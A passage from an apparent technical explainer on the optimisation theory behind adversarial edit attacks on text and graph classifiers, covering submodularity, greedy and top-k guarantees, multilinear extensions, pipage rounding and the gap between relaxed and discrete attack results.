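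This loss is monotone, meaning that another edit never lowers it. It is also submodular, meaning that an edit never gains more after other edits than before them. As Dughmi (2009), in *Submodular Functions*, defines it, whenever the set A is contained in B and edit j is in neither,

L(A with j) − L(A) ≥ L(B with j) − L(B).

Under these two conditions, top-k reaches at least 1/k of the best possible gain. The best set gains at most the sum of its edits' individual gains, which is at most k times the largest individual gain. The top-k set contains the edit with that largest gain, so it gains at least that much. An attacker who picks k near-copies of one edit comes close to this worst case.

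Top-k does better when edits overlap only a little. Suppose every edit keeps at least a fraction 1 − c of the gain it has alone, whichever other edits are made. Then the top-k set achieves at least a fraction 1 − c of the best gain, where c is called the curvature. At c = 0.1, top-k loses at most a tenth of the best gain. In the table, c is 1 because link 2 adds nothing after link 1.

At any curvature, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best gain. At each step, adding all the edits in the best set would close the remaining gap to the best loss. That set has at most k edits, and their separate gains add up to at least the gap, so one of them closes at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the initial gap, which is always below 1/e, or 36.8%.

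It can still miss the best set. If one link affects four nodes and two others affect three each, two of which are among the four, greedy gets 5 with two links while the best pair gets 6. (This assumes that the two smaller links don't overlap with each other.)

Chekuri, Calinescu and Vondrák (2007) note in *Maximizing a Submodular Set Function subject to a Matroid Constraint* that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) unless P = NP. Lower curvature c allows a better guarantee. At c = 0.5, the formula (1 − e⁻ᶜ)/c from *Symmetry and approximability of submodular maximization problems* (2011) gives 79%. A later result, 1 − c/e, cited by Fu, Zhang and Tao (2026) in *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization*, gives 82%.

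### Does the greedy guarantee cover text attacks?

Lei and colleagues applied the 1 − 1/e guarantee to text. Their L(S) is based on the classifier's highest output for a target class when the attacker may replace any word in S. This function is automatically monotone because the attacker may leave a word unchanged. Submodularity needs much stronger conditions. They prove it for a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights, and a concave, non-decreasing activation function.

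They also state it for a simplified convolutional network that reads the text in separate windows and keeps each filter's highest value. Their conditions aren't sufficient if a window holds more than one word. Suppose a filter outputs 10 on one window and 0 on another, and replacing either of two words in the second window adds 6 to that window's output. The highest value stays at 10 after either replacement alone and rises to 12 after both. The first replacement therefore adds nothing and the second adds 2, which submodularity rules out.

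The attacked networks were more complex, including one with 512 hidden units, so the guarantee doesn't explain the results. The table gives success rates (%) against a convolutional network when each method could replace up to 20% of the words.

| Method | News | Spam | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.8 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Greedy, one word at a time | 28.4 | 24.9 | 45.0 |
| Gradient-guided greedy | 45.4 | 45.3 | 55.9 |

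The gradient method relies on the linear approximation, which is poor when a synonym's embedding is far from the original word's. The gradient-guided method uses gradients only to pick five words, then tries combinations of their replacements on the real classifier, keeps the best, and repeats. It took between a fifth and a third of the greedy method's time.

Testing several words together can find combinations that a one-word search misses. However, Lei and colleagues attribute part of the improvement from joint testing to noise. Their network switched off 5% of its units at random even during the attack, which made the effect of a single word hard to measure.

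### Edits that work only together

Suppose edits 1 and 2 are worth 0 alone and 10 together, while edits 3 and 4 always add 1 each. With a budget of two, top-k and greedy both choose edits 3 and 4 and get 2. The 10 could be replaced with any larger number, so neither method guarantees any fixed fraction of the best pair's value. Rescoring after each edit helped greedy attacks overtake a fixed ranking on Mutagenicity, but it doesn't help here because greedy never chooses edit 1 or edit 2.

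A relaxed search can find the pair from a suitable starting point. If the relaxed loss is 10s₁s₂ + s₃ + s₄, the slope for edit 1 is 10s₂ and the slope for edit 2 is 10s₁. When every value starts at zero, both slopes are zero and the search raises only s₃ and s₄. When every value starts at 0.2, edits 1 and 2 have slopes of 2 and the other edits have slopes of 1, so the search favours the pair.

Uncertainty about the model can also remove this kind of dependence. Suppose a node is misclassified once its total disturbance reaches a threshold of 2, and two edits each contribute 1, so neither works alone. If the attacker knows only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, each edit raises the chance of success by one half, and the effects add. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) uses this idea to prove that the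 expected misclassification rate is submodular under certain assumptions about the thresholds. Greedy selection then has its 63% guarantee for the average over possible thresholds, but not for the particular model a white-box tester wants to attack.

### The average loss over random edits

The greedy guarantee concerns attacks that work with whole edits throughout. For an attack that ends with relaxed values s₁, …, sₙ, the useful comparison is the average loss under Bernoulli sampling, with no draws rejected. This average is the multilinear extension of L:

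F(s) = sum over all sets S of L(S) × (product of sᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − sᵢ for i not in S).

At a binary s, only one set has a nonzero probability, so F equals the true loss. Between those points, F is linear in each variable when the others stay fixed:

F(s) = (1 − sᵢ) × F(s with sᵢ = 0) + sᵢ × F(s with sᵢ = 1).

F(s) is therefore a weighted average of its values at the two ends, so F is at least as high as F(s) at one of them. Without a budget, the attacker can move s₁ to its better end, then s₂, and so on, without lowering F. The final set of edits therefore has a true loss of at least F(s). This works for any loss, including one with complementary edits. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* that every function of binary inputs has such an extension.

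The slope of F for edit i is also a very good score, because it equals the average true gain from making the whole edit when the other edits are drawn at random. But F has 2ⁿ terms, so an attacker usually has to estimate the slope from random draws, and sampling error then weakens the guarantee.

### Rounding within a budget

Rounding one variable to the better of 0 and 1 may exceed the budget. Pipage rounding avoids this by raising one fractional value and lowering another by the same amount until one of them reaches 0 or 1. *Symmetry and approximability of submodular maximization problems* credits the method to Ageev and Sviridenko, who developed it for matching problems.

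If the attacker raises sᵢ by x and lowers sⱼ by x, F becomes a quadratic function of x. Let T be a random draw of the other edits. The coefficient of x² is the average of

L(T with i) + L(T with j) − L(T with both) − L(T).

Submodularity makes this quantity zero or positive, so F is convex along the exchange and highest at one end. The attacker moves to that end and repeats the exchange with another pair. If the values sum to a whole number k, the process ends with exactly k edits and a loss of at least F(s).

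For the three links in the table, take s = (0.5, 0.5, 1) and k = 2. Independent draws give an average loss of 6.5. Pipage rounding shifts weight between links 1 and 2, and it selects links 1 and 3 because they give a loss of 8, compared with 7 for links 2 and 3. The method can fail when edits are complementary. Suppose two edits give a loss of 10 together and 0 alone, with s = (0.5, 0.5) and k = 1. The average loss F is then 2.5, but rounding to either edit gives 0, because the average comes entirely from draws that make both edits and exceed the budget.

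Fu and colleagues describe a randomised version that doesn't need to evaluate the loss. It chooses between the two ends of each exchange with probabilities that keep the average of every sᵢ unchanged. For the earlier projected values 0.825, 0.525, 0.425 and 0.225, exchanging the first two gives (1, 0.35) with probability 0.731 and (0.35, 1) otherwise. Further exchanges always end with exactly two edits, whereas independent sampling often used more or fewer. Only the guarantee about the loss needs submodularity, so a graph attack could use this method to avoid wasting its budget even if its loss isn't submodular.

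Karalias, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints*, obtain a guarantee for any loss by replacing the independent draws. They split s into a weighted average of sets that each contain exactly k edits:

1. Take the top-k set for the current values.
2. Give it the largest weight that leaves a valid remainder. This weight is the smaller of two numbers: the lowest value inside the set, and 1 minus the highest value outside it.
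3. Subtract the weighted set, rescale the remainder so that it again adds up to k, and repeat.

The four projected values split as follows.

| Edits in the set | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.525 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.175 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.05 |

The weights of the sets containing edit 1 add up to 0.825, its original value, and the same holds for the other edits. The attacker computes the true loss of all four sets and keeps the best. That set can't be worse than the weighted average of the four, or than the top-k set, which is always first on the list. There are at most n sets to check. Karalias and colleagues tested the method on problems such as maximum coverage, where it beat greedy selection on some datasets but did poorly on a Twitch network. Its value for attacks is untested.

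A penalty offers another route. Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, trained a network to output probabilities for graph problems such as finding the largest clique, and penalised sets that broke a constraint. For an attacker whose loss lies between 0 and 1, the corresponding objective is

average loss − probability of exceeding the budget.

This is also linear in each variable, so the attacker can round the variables one at a time. If the starting value is positive, the final set must be within budget, because any set over budget scores zero or less. For the four projected values, the chance of exceeding the budget is 28.6%. If the average loss were 0.7, the attacker would be certain to find a valid pair or smaller set with a loss of at least 0.414.

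Karalias and Loukas also consider rescaling the probabilities so that the expected total lies in the middle of the permitted range. For up to k edits out of n, their bound on the chance of leaving that range is 2exp(−k²/2n). With 270 edits and Cora's 3.7 million pairs, the bound is about 1.98, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound does not account for how small most of the probabilities are, so the true chance may be far lower. Rounding one variable at a time after rescaling can guarantee a good objective or a valid set, but not both.

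### Why the loss on a fractional graph is different

Most relaxed attacks compute the loss on one fractional graph instead of F, and the two generally differ.

Suppose the relaxed loss for one edit is 4s(1 − s), where s = 0 leaves the edit out and s = 1 makes it. This loss peaks at 1 when s = 0.5, but it is 0 at both endpoints. The multilinear extension is 0 everywhere because it is a weighted average of the two endpoint losses. Better rounding can't recover the loss found at s = 0.5, because neither discrete input has a positive loss.

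Using the same link more than once can create this difference. In a two-layer graph network, information can travel from a node to a neighbour and back, so the link's strength s enters the calculation twice, as s². When s is 0 or 1, s² equals s. At s = 0.5, the fractional network uses s² = 0.25, but if the link is randomly kept or removed with equal probability, s² averages 0.5. A loss of 4s − 4s² combines single and double use of the link. The network's nonlinear functions and the weights that depend on a node's number of neighbours add further differences.

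Rounding variables one at a time remains safe for some relaxed losses. Wang and colleagues minimise a cost and require it to be concave in each variable separately. An attacker who maximises a loss needs it to be convex in each variable, so that one of the two endpoints is always at least as high as any point between them. The function 4s(1 − s) is concave, so it fails this condition. *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) credits Karalias and Loukas with essentially proposing the rounding procedure and Wang and colleagues with the concavity condition. Wang and colleagues could design their relaxed objectives to satisfy it, but an attacker has to work with the victim's network, and there is no reason to expect its loss to be convex in each variable.

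Some guarantees survive discretisation when the objective depends on overall proportions. *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) studies problems that assign each node one of q states on graphs where no node has more than D neighbours. The objectives depend on the share of nodes in each state and the number of links between states, divided by the number of nodes. If the objective is a weighted sum of these quantities plus a constant (an affine function), some single assignment is always at least as good as the average over random assignments.

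For other objectives, the error depends on whether the graph splits easily. Suppose deleting at most εn links from a graph of n nodes leaves pieces of at most K nodes. Le and Weber prove that a single assignment can match any average set of proportions to within

4ε + 2(1 + D)rK/n,

where r depends only on q and equals 3 for two states. A path of a million nodes splits into pieces of 500 after about 2,000 deletions, so the error is at most 0.017. The error in the objective is at most this number times the objective's Lipschitz constant, its greatest rate of change.

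On expanders, which are graphs that can't be split without cutting many links, the error can persist however large the graph is. Suppose the goal is to divide the nodes into equal halves while cutting few links. If all the nodes are put in one state or all in the other, with equal probability, then on average half the nodes are in each state and no links are cut. The average meets both goals, but every individual assignment is either unbalanced or cuts many links. These results concern labels on nodes, so they don't directly bound the error of an attack that flips links.

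### Separating relaxation from conversion

The discretisation gap mixes losses that rounding causes with losses that no rounding could avoid. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* separates them for networks that minimise an error. With the signs reversed for an attacker, let R* be the best relaxed loss within the budget and D* the best loss from whole edits. Let R be the relaxed loss that the attack reached and D its loss after conversion. Then

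D* − D = (R* − R) + (R − D) − (R* − D*).

The left side is the attack's shortfall, the amount by which the best allowed set of edits would have beaten it. R* − R is the loss from imperfect relaxed optimisation, and R − D is the discretisation gap. R* − D* is the relaxation gap, the part of the best relaxed loss that whole edits can't reach. This gap is never negative because the relaxed search includes every allowed set of whole edits.

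The table applies this to three examples. The two-word text comes from the discussion of MANGO. In the complementary pair, the search started at zero and chose the two edits worth 1 each.

| Example | R* | D* | R | D | Discretisation gap | Relaxation gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s(1 − s) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-word text, both words fixed at once | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
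| Complementary pair, search from zero | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Only the two-word attack would benefit from better rounding. In the 4s(1 − s) example, the gap is large even though the attack has already found the best result. The search for the complementary pair has no gap but misses four fifths of the possible loss.

Relaxed values close to 0 or 1 don't rule out a shortfall either. The logic-gate paper proves that the shortfall can stay fixed as a network grows, even if the relaxed solution is optimal and every individual choice becomes almost certain. Many small rounding errors can add up. If 1,000 interchangeable edits each have a relaxed value of 0.001, rounding them all down to 0 removes the equivalent of one whole edit.

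In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, gradients accurately predicted the effect of fixing the most probable gate. The predictions were often wrong when the gate was instead chosen for having the best predicted effect, because that search favoured large changes, for which a linear approximation is poor. Top-k selection on gradients may have the same weakness, since it picks the edits with the most extreme predictions.

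A tester can measure R and D directly, but finding D* usually requires an exhaustive search, which is possible on small inputs such as the earlier 30-node graph with a budget of three. Running the attack on a few such graphs would show whether its discretisation gap comes with a shortfall from D*.
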